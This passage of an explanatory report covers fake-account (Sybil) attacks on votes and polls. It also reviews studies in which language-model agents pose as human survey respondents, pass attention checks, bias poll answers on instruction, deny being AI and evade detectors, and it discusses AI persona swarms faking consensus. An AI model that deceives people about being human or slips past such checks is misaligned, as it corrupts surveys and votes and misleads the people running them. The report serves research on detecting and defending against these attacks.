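But a slight difference in opinion between voters and abstainers can have the same effect without an attacker. If 60% of the 4,800 voters support a change and 49% of the abstainers do, it passes even though only 49.8% of the 64,000 eligible people want it.

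An organiser with a membership list can usually work out μ but can only estimate σ. Overestimating either one makes the rule safer but blocks more changes. An open poll has no membership list, so μ has no definite value and the worst-case limit can't be used. The limit for a random sample depends only on the fakes' share of the ballots, which the organiser could estimate, but visitors to an open poll are rarely a random sample of any group.

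Delegation could replace some of the missing votes. If every abstainer handed their vote to an active account with the same opinion, a yes-or-no vote would count as if everyone had voted, and the limit would return to one third of all accounts. Meir and colleagues assume that each abstainer finds the active voter closest to their own view, which they call a strong assumption. In their model, delegating to a fake account does no harm because that account votes as the abstainer would have. A real attacker could advertise one opinion and vote for the other, and in a town where 59,200 people delegate, a popular fake account would control far more than one vote.

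### Choosing among several options

Adding virtual votes works less well with three or more options. Suppose a town must decide what to do with an empty lot, and 100 accounts vote. 40 genuine voters want a library, 38 want a park, and the other 22 accounts are fake and vote for the park, which leads by 60 to 40. If the option with the most votes wins, the organiser can stop the park only by adding at least 60 virtual votes for leaving the lot empty. But then the fakes can stop the genuine voters from building anything. Even if all 78 genuine voters backed the library, the 22 fakes could vote for the empty lot and bring it to 82 votes. Meir and colleagues show that combining virtual votes with this voting rule cannot be both safe and live once fakes exceed 20%, even at full turnout.

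Requiring one option to win more than 1/2 + σ/2 of all votes avoids the problem. The one-third limit for full turnout still applies. In the example, the park has 60% and needs more than 61%, so the lot stays empty even though nobody voted for that. Meir and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen under the rule.

If voters rank the options, the organiser can compare them in pairs. An option that beats every other one head to head is called a Condorcet winner. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* adapts this idea by first eliminating every option that does not beat the status quo with a σ/2 supermajority. A remaining option wins if it beats all the others by the same supermajority, and if none does, the status quo stays. Shahaf and colleagues give an efficient procedure for this, based on one that Ramon Llull described in 1299. It compares two options at a time and keeps the winner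 for the next comparison. The final winner must also beat any remaining options it has not yet faced.

The rule has a gap, because the first step can remove the option that genuine voters like best. Suppose there are 90 genuine voters and 10 fakes, so that an option needs 55 votes to stay in:

- 46 genuine voters prefer the library to the park and the park to the empty lot.
- 44 genuine voters prefer the empty lot to the library and the library to the park.
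- The 10 fakes prefer the park to the empty lot and the empty lot to the library.

The park beats the empty lot by 56 to 44 and stays in. The library loses to the empty lot by 46 to 54, although genuine voters favour it by 46 to 44. The park wins as the only option left, even though all 90 genuine voters prefer the library. This breaks the 2019 definition of safety, under which the winner must be the option that would win on genuine ballots alone. The version that Meir and colleagues use a year later prevents this by requiring the winner to beat every other option, including those that lost to the status quo. The park would then lose to the library by 10 to 90, and the lot would stay empty.

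When a community votes on several yes-or-no questions at once, the same fakes can attack all of them. Meir and colleagues give an example with 60 genuine voters, 21 fakes and three proposals, each supported by a different group of 20 genuine voters. The fakes vote Yes to everything, so under simple majority every proposal passes by 41 to 40, although two thirds of the genuine voters oppose it. Applying the supermajority to each question separately is safe. With 26% fakes the threshold is 63%, so all three proposals fail.

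### Setting a number

Some votes set a number, such as a membership fee. If each voter names a figure and prefers results closer to it, the median is a natural choice, because no other figure beats it in a head-to-head vote. It also limits the effect of extreme answers. Suppose 91 genuine voters each name a different whole number from 10 to 100, and 10 fakes all name 1,000. The fakes raise the average from 55 to about 149, but the median only from 55 to 60.

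Even that shift is more than the genuine voters asked for, and Shahaf and colleagues remove it by discarding votes. If the median of all votes is above the current figure, the organiser drops as many of the highest votes as there are fake accounts and takes the median again. If the new median is still above the current figure, it becomes the result. Otherwise the current figure stays. If the original median is below the current figure, the organiser drops the lowest votes instead and adopts the new median only if it is still below.

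Suppose the fee is now 40. Dropping the ten highest votes removes the fakes and returns the median to 55. If the fakes vote for 0 instead, the first median is 50, and the organiser drops ten genuine votes, those from 91 to 100. The fee then rises only to 45. This result counts as safe because it lies between the current fee and the genuine voters' choice, but the fakes have blocked two thirds of the increase.

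Shahaf and colleagues also describe a more cautious rule, which moves the fee only to the nearest figure anyone named in the direction a supermajority wants. In this example, the fee would rise to 41. Both rules can still change the fee as long as fakes stay below one third. Neither works without a current value, because the organiser then cannot tell whether to distrust the highest or the lowest figures.

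Meir and colleagues showed that discarding the outer votes gives the same result as adding virtual votes at the current figure and taking the median. With ten virtual votes at 40, the median of all the votes is 55 in the first case and 45 in the second. The same limits for abstention therefore apply.

### Rules that make extra votes pointless

All these rules assume a limit on the share of fake voters. Other researchers drop this assumption and look for false-name-proof rules, under which nobody can gain by voting more than once. The organiser would not need to know which accounts are fake, because nobody would have a reason to create them.

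Simple majority rewards fake accounts, because a voter on the losing side can always add enough of them to win. For two options, one rule that removes this incentive selects an option if every ballot supports it and otherwise flips a fair coin. Someone who prefers A has a reason to vote once, to force the coin flip if everyone else chose B, but gains nothing from a second vote. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) admit in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that this rule is nearly worthless, because A has only a 50% chance against B even if 100 people prefer A and one prefers B.

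No better rule exists under the usual conditions. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) considers rules that treat all options alike and never leave anyone worse off for having voted. If such a rule also gives nobody a reason to cast extra ballots of any kind, it must pick an option at random with some fixed probability, and otherwise draw two options at random and apply the unanimity rule to them.

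With ten options, even a unanimous favourite wins at most 20% of the time under such a rule, since that is the chance that it is one of the two drawn. (The fixed probability of a purely random choice only makes this worse.)

Conitzer's theorem covers rules that use chance. Bonifacio and Fioravanti study rules without chance and require less protection, since their main condition covers only exact copies of a voter's own ballot. They still find no rule that protects against copies, never penalises voting and treats all options alike. If someone adds a copy of their ballot, protection against copies means the result can't improve for them, and because casting an extra ballot never hurts, it can't get worse either. The result must stay the same, so it can depend only on which ballots appear, not on how many times. A vote of 1,000 to 1 must then end the same way as a vote of 1 to 1. But a rule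 without chance that treats both options and both voters alike can't pick a winner in a 1-to-1 vote.

Their main impossibility theorem, from 2025, concerns votes on which items to choose from a list, such as which candidates to hire. It shows that no voting rule can provide the two protections and also meet three other conditions if voters may have any preferences. The rule must treat all items alike, which is a somewhat weaker requirement than treating every possible combination alike. It must also allow every combination as a possible result and depend only on each voter's favourite combination.

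Some voting rules give an attacker no benefit from extra accounts if each item is good or bad for a voter regardless of what else the group picks. One such rule chooses every item that at least one voter wants, and another chooses only items that every voter wants. However, a single account can add any item under the first rule and block any item under the second. Preferences can also easily fail to meet the condition. For example, Bonifacio and Fioravanti imagine a hiring committee member who would welcome either of two professors but expects chaos if the department hires both.

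### How the status quo changes the problem

Under Conitzer's theorem, a voting rule that treats all options alike can only decide by chance when voters disagree. The theorem does not apply to the rules of Shahaf and colleagues because those rules give the status quo a special position.

The special position of the status quo is only part of the explanation. Bonifacio and Fioravanti's argument about copied ballots does not assume that a rule treats all options alike, so a rule that favours the status quo and gives nobody a reason to copy a ballot must still ignore how many people voted each way. Such a rule could, for example, pass a change only when nobody objects, but it could not follow a majority.

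The σ/2 supermajority follows the majority because Shahaf and colleagues also gave up trying to make extra votes pointless. If a change has 54 votes out of 100 and needs more than 55%, a supporter can pass it by casting three more ballots, which raises its share to 55.3%. The rule allows for this as long as all the fakes together stay within the assumed σ. Conitzer's approach needs no estimate of σ, but voters' preferences barely affect its result. The supermajority rule does follow those preferences, but its protection depends on how accurate the estimate is.

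A third approach is to put a price on each extra vote. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that a voter's first vote is free and each further one costs c, a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. Under their rule, if both options have votes, the leader wins with probability 1/2 + c for a lead of one vote, 1/2 + 2c for a lead of two, and so on up to certainty. An extra vote costs c and raises the chance of winning by at most c, so nobody gains by casting one. If c is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of four guarantees a win.

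As the electorate grows, close results become rare, and the chance that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 100%. But if winning is worth $10,000 to a voter and an account costs $1, then c, the cost of an account divided by the value of winning, is 0.0001, and the rule is certain to pick the majority's choice only when it leads by at least 5,000 votes.

The rule also fails when supporters share the cost of extra votes. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that withstands such groups. When c is 0.1 and support for each side is between one third and two thirds, their rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in very large electorates. Making a Sybil attack too expensive is therefore much harder when an organised campaign can split the bill than when a single voter pays.

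### Square-root voting by tokens

If each wallet (blockchain account) gets votes equal to the square root of its token holding, splitting a holding evenly over n wallets multiplies its votes by √n. A holding of 10,000 tokens carries 100 votes in one wallet and 1,000 votes in 100 wallets. It carries 10,000 votes in 10,000 wallets, the same as if each token carried one vote.

The square-root rule comes from quadratic voting, in which V votes cost V² credits, so people who care more can buy more votes, but each additional vote costs more than the last. The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl established its advantages on the assumption that each person has a single verified identity. In *An Efficient and Sybil Attack Resistant Voting Mechanism*, Lenzi (2024) calls a rule efficient if it picks the option with the greatest total value to the voters. He notes that quadratic voting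 is efficient but open to splitting, while a rule of one token, one vote withstands splitting but is not efficient.

Lenzi's own proposal is meant to be both. Voters deposit money on the options and receive some or all of it back, depending on the result, and a voter who splits a deposit loses more than they gain. The proof assumes that voters do not form groups, are indifferent to risk and hold beliefs of a particular form. The scheme also weakens the incentive to vote, because each deposit submitted divides everybody's expected gain from voting by 1.5. With 100 deposits, that gain is divided by about 4 × 10¹⁷, which leaves practically no reason to take part.

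*Concave is the New Linear* shows that in any system where votes depend only on a wallet's balance, an attacker can gain votes in proportion to their tokens by splitting them across wallets. Supporters of square-root voting have argued that blockchain fees would make splitting unprofitable, or that a different curve would work better, but neither change prevents this. The attack is possible whenever some balance, m, carries votes. An attacker fills as many wallets as possible with m tokens each, so doubling the tokens doubles the wallets and the votes. With a fee per wallet, each wallet costs m tokens plus the fee, and the votes still grow in proportion to the attacker's tokens.

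The proof also gives the exact number of votes that a large holder can reach under concave rules, where each additional token in a wallet adds fewer votes than the one before. Under the square-root rule, a holder gets the most votes by leaving as many tokens in each wallet as were spent on its fee. With a fee of *c* tokens per wallet, a holder who starts with *a* tokens gets about *a*/(2√*c*) votes. If the fee is one token, 10,000 tokens fill 5,000 wallets and produce 5,000 votes. Quadrupling the fee only halves that to 2,500 votes, which is still 25 times what the holder would get with a single wallet.

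The researchers then replayed 50 real proposals, the ten most recently completed as of April 2026 from each of five blockchain organisations. For each proposal, they calculated what it would cost an attacker, in tokens and fees, to match all the votes holders had cast.

| Organisation | Average cost with one vote per token | Average cost under square-root voting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 times |
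| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 times |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 times |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 times |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 times |

At Uniswap, the same $74,900 kept in one wallet would give only 0.38% of the votes needed, so nearly all of the attacker's power comes from splitting the money across wallets. Rules that reduce the voting power of large holdings more sharply are cheaper to attack. If votes grow with the fourth root of the balance, the cost at Uniswap falls to about $1,300.

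These calculations apply the rules to past votes and assume that everyone except the attacker leaves their tokens where they were. The researchers note that a visible attack might bring out more voters. Large holders could also split their own tokens. If they all did, the attacker's discount would disappear, but so would the limit that the square-root rule was meant to place on large holders.

Higher fees or refundable deposits per wallet do not solve the problem, because they lower the number of votes per token but leave votes proportional to tokens. A fee that rises with each wallet a person owns could work, but charging it requires knowing which wallets belong to the same person. Researchers have suggested combining systems instead, for example by requiring a proposal to pass both a square-root vote and an ordinary token vote. An attacker who wins the square-root vote cheaply must still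 pay full price to win the token vote. However, this again lets large holders block any proposal they dislike.

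## Experiments with AI programs that answer as people

To estimate the share of fake voters from a sample of accounts, an organiser needs to know how many fakes the check catches and how many genuine voters it wrongly flags. Automated accounts used to be fairly easy to catch because simple bots answered at random or repeated the same text. An AI respondent, a program that uses a language model to fill in a survey or poll as if it were a person, can give sensible answers to questions it has never seen. The main experiments use opinion surveys, often paid ones, instead of votes. But in these surveys, as in open polls, strangers submit forms and somebody has to decide which ones count.

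### A program that passes as a survey respondent

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025, reports the experiment that started the current argument. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program with two parts. One part reads the survey page, including pictures and the sound from videos, and enters the answers with typing and mouse use that resemble a person's. The other part is a language model that chooses the answers. The main experiments used OpenAI's o4-mini.

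Before each survey, Westwood gave the model a persona with an age, gender, race, education, income, party and home state, drawn at random with probabilities based on Census estimates. The program kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would agree with them. A prompt of about 500 words told the model to answer in character and show ordinary human limitations, but gave no instructions for particular questions. Westwood adjusted the prompt using two kinds of question and did not change it for the rest. He ran each core experiment 300 times, with a new persona each time.

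Survey companies rely on attention checks to weed out careless people and simple bots. These are questions that are easy for anyone who reads them, such as an instruction to select a particular option. Westwood took 20 attention checks from published research and ran each one 300 times. The program made ten mistakes in those 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president. Another type of trap is a task that is easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. The program declined 97.7% of these requests.

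One question told humans to type the number 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The program typed 17 every time, and Westwood reports that seven of nine other models did the same.

Commercial AI agents can operate a web browser for their users. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested agents from three companies and found that they often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys not meant for them. But instructions can change this. When Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, told nine agent set-ups to identify as human, only one regularly admitted using AI, in 40% of its runs. The default behaviour of commercial agents therefore offers some protection against a lazy survey-taker, but much less against somebody who sets out to deceive.

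Westwood's personas were also consistent from one question to the next. Those in the lowest income bracket reported an average rent of $591 a month, and those in the highest reported $2,154. Personas with postgraduate degrees named 95.5% of state capitals correctly, while those who had not finished high school managed 30%. (The overall score of 74.8% is, as Westwood admits, unrealistically high for the public.)

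The experiment shows that the AI's answers get past existing checks, but not that they match what a real population would say, because Westwood did not compare them with those of a large human sample. To save time, he also usually sent the questions straight to the language model and skipped the part of the program that operates the survey page. He demonstrated the complete process separately on Qualtrics, a widely used survey platform. The 99.8% therefore mostly measures whether the model can answer correctly, and is weaker evidence that a whole visit to a survey site would look human.

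### Ten to 52 responses in a national poll

Westwood added short instructions to the prompt to test whether the program could bias a poll. Without them, 86.3% of the personas named China as America's main military rival. The share fell to 11.7% when Westwood instructed them never to answer in a way that was negative toward China. In another test, Westwood instructed them to favour one party in their answers but report their own party truthfully. The Republican candidate's share for the 2028 presidential election rose from 38.3% to 97.3% when the favoured party was the Republicans, and fell to 1% when it was the Democrats. The mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents hardly changed, so a pollster who checked only the sample's balance of parties would not have noticed the bias.

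A sample made up only of such personas would look absurd, but Westwood is concerned that an attacker could add a few of them to a sample of real people. He analyzed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 responses, depending on the poll, would have changed which candidate led. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken between 55 and 97.

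To flip a close yes-or-no vote, an attacker needs one more fake than the size of the lead. In a sample of 1,599, each percentage point of the lead is about 16 people. Few fakes were needed because the race was close, and an attacker who could get crude bots into the sample would need just as many. AI matters because it makes the added responses harder to find and remove.

Averaging several polls gives only limited protection. Westwood simulated ten polls of 1,500 people each, with an attacker reaching only five of them. Fewer than 30 biased responses in each of those five were enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie. Thirty extra responses for one side move a poll of that size by about two points, so adding them to five polls moves the average of all ten by about one point.

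Westwood estimates that a completed survey costs about five cents in model fees, so 52 responses would cost $2.60. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) repeats these figures and says that the responses would have flipped the predicted outcome. But the calculation assumes that the fake responses are already in the sample. Westwood notes that an attacker would need accounts on a survey panel, and that the panel would have to select them. He thinks that surveys with open enrolment are most at risk, and that polls which contact people through random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune.

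The accounts are likely to be the expensive part of an attack. Suppose a pollster invites members at random from a panel of 200,000, and everyone is equally likely to respond. About 6,300 accounts, or 3.1% of the panel, would have to be fake for the sample to contain 52 fakes. If only one genuine member in ten answers an invitation while the fakes always do, the attacker needs about 650. Getting even that many is a much bigger undertaking than spending $2.60. An open poll doesn't select its respondents, so the attacker needs only one account per fake vote.

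### One survey and a managed panel

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make this gap their main objection in *Reply to Westwood*. They submitted the reply to PNAS on 27 February 2026 and published it unchanged after the journal rejected it on 22 May. They declare that one of them, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and that David Rothschild used to advise it. Prolific depends on customers believing that its participants are real, so the authors are not neutral, but that does not affect whether their argument is sound.

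Critics say that Westwood and others treat three different things as one. In the first, a person asks a chatbot for help with some answers. In the second, a program completes a survey after somebody gives it the link. In the third, a program keeps an account on a panel and takes one survey after another without human help. The critics accept that Westwood demonstrated the second but say that nobody in this field has tested the third. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch record each member's devices and behaviour over time and look for groups of accounts that behave unusually. A program that can pass one survey must still build up a believable history on the panel and avoid resembling the attacker's other accounts. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, compares passing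 one survey to taking money from a piggy bank, and keeping up a panel account to taking it from a bank vault.

The objection is right about what Westwood's experiment proved, but it is less reassuring about a determined attacker, because an account's history protects a panel only while the person who built that history still holds the account. In his own research on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker identities. He also found that many accounts researchers had taken for bots belonged to people in India. When shown pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% of the suspect respondents used the Indian name, and his team later spoke to some of them by video. An organiser who finds strange answers therefore can't assume that a program wrote them.

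Rothschild and colleagues also complain that nobody can check Westwood's central claims because he withheld his code. Westwood writes in his article that he published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them to a survey site, to prevent misuse. Other researchers can therefore repeat the attention-check experiment but not the complete visit to a survey site, which is the part that matters most for this dispute.

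### How common AI respondents are

In a 2026 letter to PNAS, Westwood and Samuel Frederick argued that AI contamination of surveys is "real and substantial". They audited one survey platform and used typing speed and pasting to identify AI use. Rothschild and colleagues object that the letter includes no questionnaire, sampling method or analysis code, and no sign that Westwood and Frederick first tried the known ways of discouraging AI use. They conclude that a typical researcher would find less AI use than the letter reports.

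For votes, a bigger difficulty is that a check for pasting does not distinguish a program from a person who copies text from a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer damages the survey but is still one person with one account, so they would not count as a fake voter.

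Unusual response times are also weak evidence of bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested that the pattern of response times in one of their own Prolific datasets might mean bots were already present. Chetverikov argued in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that such patterns do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted this, but presented videos of bots, built by prompting alone, completing three standard behavioural experiments.

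Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, avoided much of this uncertainty by testing their checks on people first. They gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to a range of AI agents. People often failed some of the tests, which would have made human samples look full of AI, so the researchers kept only the five that fewer than 2% of the people and more than 40% of the commercial agents failed. One of these looks at how a respondent types, and others contain instructions that only software would normally read. Of the people tested, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, as did every run of the commercial agents with basic instructions.

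The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms. The last column of the table corrects for wrongly flagged people, using the method from the discussion of sampling accounts. This correction assumes that the tests catch every AI respondent and that online participants fail them by mistake as often as the people tested in person.

| Platform | Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests | Estimated share of AI respondents |
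|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| CloudResearch's MTurk sample | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The estimates are probably too high for most platforms, because a person at home can fail by pasting text or looking something up. The samples are also small. On Prolific, 12 people out of 200 failed, which does not differ significantly from the result for the people tested in person. The MTurk figure is so high that, if the sample were an electorate and the estimate were correct, no voting rule could be both safe and live. (Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers at the end of July 2026.)

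Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They flagged 11% to 16% of MTurk responses as coming from agents, and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged responses showed low comprehension and consistency, whereas the language-model agents that they ran for comparison did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers conclude that most of the flagged MTurk responses probably came from older kinds of bots.

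Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood declined an invitation to take part. He points to Prolific's financial interest and says that nobody outside the company can test the tool. The results differ from Zhang and colleagues', but both studies could be right, because Gordon and colleagues looked mainly for signs of an automated browser, while the other tests also catch some people who use a chatbot.

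Xu and Malkin found a similar difference between platforms when they surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025. They suspected language model use in under 10% of cases on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. They found nobody who used an agent to complete the survey.

All these platforms recruit or screen their members. A survey that anyone with a link can enter is closer to an open poll, and one such survey fared much worse. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot-care study from September 2025 that expected about 60 responses. It received 32 in the first three weeks, then the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. They do not know this for certain, but genuine participants are unlikely to have sent so many responses to a small specialist survey.

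### Agents against safeguards

Stronger models have appeared since Westwood's experiment, but even weak ones can pass ordinary attention checks. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, tested three open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all small enough to run on one computer. The models completed the test survey in most of 600 runs and passed the attention checks in every completed run. They also did well on questions about pictures they could not see, because they read text labels on the page that described each image.

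When the researchers replaced the labels with meaningless ones, accuracy on the image questions fell to near chance. Three models that could process images were mostly unable to navigate the survey, and only one finished any runs. But that one partly made up for the lack of useful labels, and the researchers expect the defence to weaken as such models improve. The defence also makes voting harder for genuine voters who are blind, because their screen readers use the same labels to describe images.

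Rilla and colleagues ran nine AI agent set-ups 40 times each in early 2026 and compared them with 3,242 people on Prolific. Every set-up failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine. Written answers separated agents from people best, while the agents' timing and numerical ratings were much closer to those of people. Three set-ups used open models on the researchers' own computer for the price of electricity, and the other six cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. These figures exclude hardware and set-up costs, but Rilla and colleagues think the low running costs make current estimates of AI use a poor guide to the future.

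*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) summarises a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which a video check did better. About 98% of Prolific respondents passed it, compared with 17% of 240 agent runs. Westwood had reported that his program passed video checks easily, so the result seems to depend on the particular video and agent.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much it helps an attacker to know the checks in advance. Independent experts built six agents without knowledge of the survey, and the checks caught all of them. The checks also caught every autonomous run of the commercial agents under an expanded version of Westwood's prompt. These results are hard to reconcile with Dartmouth's statement that every existing detection method failed to identify Westwood's program, although Zhang and colleagues did not have that program.

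A seventh designer, who had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that the tests never caught. However, the designer left out one of the five tests, a browser check, to avoid breaking its terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 a run, while the survey paid $1.

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tried to detect AI answers from their text alone. They took three surveys from before 2020, when the answers were certain to be human, and had an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate individual respondents. They measured detection by the chance that a randomly chosen AI submission looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guesswork. The best existing detectors averaged 0.61. A new method reached 0.75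 by comparing all of one person's answers with each other, because people vary more than agents in how much they write.

| Check | Share of agent runs it caught | Share of people it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's tool (Gordon and colleagues) | 100% | 0% |
| Five tests, designers did not know them (Zhang and colleagues) | 100% | 2.4% |
| Video check (Çelebi and colleagues) | 83% | 2% |
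| Comparison of all written answers (Wang and colleagues) | 27.7% | 5% |
| Best existing text detectors (Wang and colleagues) | 12.0% | 5% |
| Four tests, designer knew them (Zhang and colleagues) | 0% | 2.4% |

These rates vary too much for a community to use them to estimate its own share of fake voters. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts are fake, and the organiser believes that a check catches 27.7% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine voters. If that is true, the check flags about 73 accounts and the formula gives a correct estimate of 10% fake. If the attacker's program is somewhat better and the check catches only 12% of fakes, it flags 57 accounts and the formula gives 3.1%. The organiser then sets the threshold for a change at 51.5% instead of a safe 55%. Removing the flagged accounts would not help much either, since 45 of the 57 belong to genuine voters.

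### From a survey to a vote

A survey has dozens of questions, while a yes-or-no ballot may consist of a single click. Written answers separated agents from people best in Rilla and colleagues' study, and examining how respondents typed was the most effective of Zhang and colleagues' tests, but a ballot usually involves no writing or typing. Wang and colleagues found that their method became less accurate as they removed written answers. An organiser who examines only the ballots would therefore probably catch a smaller share of agents than these checks catch in a long survey.

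A simple script can choose Yes in an unprotected web poll as well as an AI respondent can, so the experiments add little to what was already possible there. They matter more where an organiser asks for something else along with the vote. For example, a community might ask new members a few questions before they can vote, require a written reason with each ballot, or have a moderator read an applicant's earlier posts. Westwood's results suggest that a program could supply plausible text in all three cases, though none of these studies tested this.

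Cost is less likely to deter people from using AI agents in votes than in paid surveys. Zhang and colleagues consider undetected agents unlikely on paid surveys partly because nobody would spend $6.23 on a run that earns $1. Someone trying to change the result of a vote doesn't need to earn money from each account. In a community of 1,000 where a change fails by 40 votes, 41 runs at $6.23 would cost about $255. Many people would pay that to win a decision about a building or a budget, if they already had the accounts. The attacker would also have to know the checks in advance, which is why Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests. If an organiser uses the same registration questions for every vote, attackers have time to practise.

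These studies also test whether a person or a program filled in the form, but that is only part of checking a vote. A person who passes every test may already have voted from ten other accounts. If a person logs in and an agent fills in the answers, the vote can still be genuine as long as the person has no other account.

None of the experiments placed AI respondents in a real vote, and Westwood's figures for seven polls were calculated from published results. Zhang and colleagues come closest to showing an actual shift. They asked participants to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 in the MTurk sample and 0.86 among the people tested in person. After the researchers removed the responses that had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which did not differ significantly from the in-person figure. The suspect responses had therefore changed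 the result of a real survey. But people who use AI to answer surveys would be expected to differ from everyone else on the ethics of doing so. The effect might be much smaller on most other questions, unless somebody was steering the answers.

### Coordinated personas and the appearance of consensus

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that an attacker could also use AI personas to influence genuine voters before the vote. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, work toward a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. Such a swarm needs little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Earlier networks of fake accounts were easier to detect because they tended to repeat the same messages on a fixed schedule.

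The argument is that people treat agreement as a sign that a view is sound, or at least popular. Agreement is evidence of this when people reach the view independently, but a thousand accounts controlled by one person carry no more information than that person's opinion. A swarm could spread the same claim through communities that normally disagree and have its accounts like each other's posts, making a minority view seem to have support on all sides. Some genuine users would then move toward the apparent majority and repeat the claim. Schroeder and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus".

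This is a forecast. The researchers say the harms depend on how platforms recommend and moderate content, and could be reduced if people move to smaller communities and trusted news outlets. They cite laboratory studies in which language models changed people's firmly held beliefs, and deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but neither is a measured case of a swarm changing the outcome of a vote.

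Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example is the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers could not detect any change in opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of human labour, which AI could remove. That would help a new campaign if the 2016 one failed to persuade people because it posted too little. It would help less if the posts mostly reached people who already agreed, because posting more would not by itself reach a different audience. A swarm would also have to keep many accounts in good standing for months, and Rothschild and colleagues' complaint that nobody has tested this on survey panels applies here too.

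If the forecast is right, the rules that protect a vote from fake ballots would not help, because the people the swarm persuaded would be real voters. In a community of 1,000 where 480 people want a change and 520 oppose it, an attacker needs 41 fake votes to pass it by simple majority. Persuading opponents takes only 21 people, because each one who switches removes a vote from one side and adds it to the other.

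Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to check continuously for accounts that act together in ways unlikely among independent people, and to submit to public audits. They expect attackers to respond by imitating real grassroots movements, and they warn that platforms may mistake genuine users for bots. A community that barred accounts from voting because they had posted similar appeals on the same day might well exclude members of a trade union.

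## Measurements of fake voting on platforms

Fake accounts are easier to count than fake votes. Anyone can see whom an account follows and what it posts, but a poll on X (formerly Twitter) shows only the totals. Studies of live platforms therefore mostly count accounts. To study voting, researchers usually take records of past votes and calculate how extra votes would have changed the result.

### Fake accounts on X and Bluesky

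During the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the research firm Trollrensics found more than 550 fake accounts on X that together had spread over 23,000 messages favouring radical-right parties. Researchers traced at least 225 of them to Nigeria. According to Alliance4Europe's *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X*, some of the same accounts reappeared before Hungary's election in April 2026 and boosted posts supporting Russia and the prime minister, Viktor Orbán.

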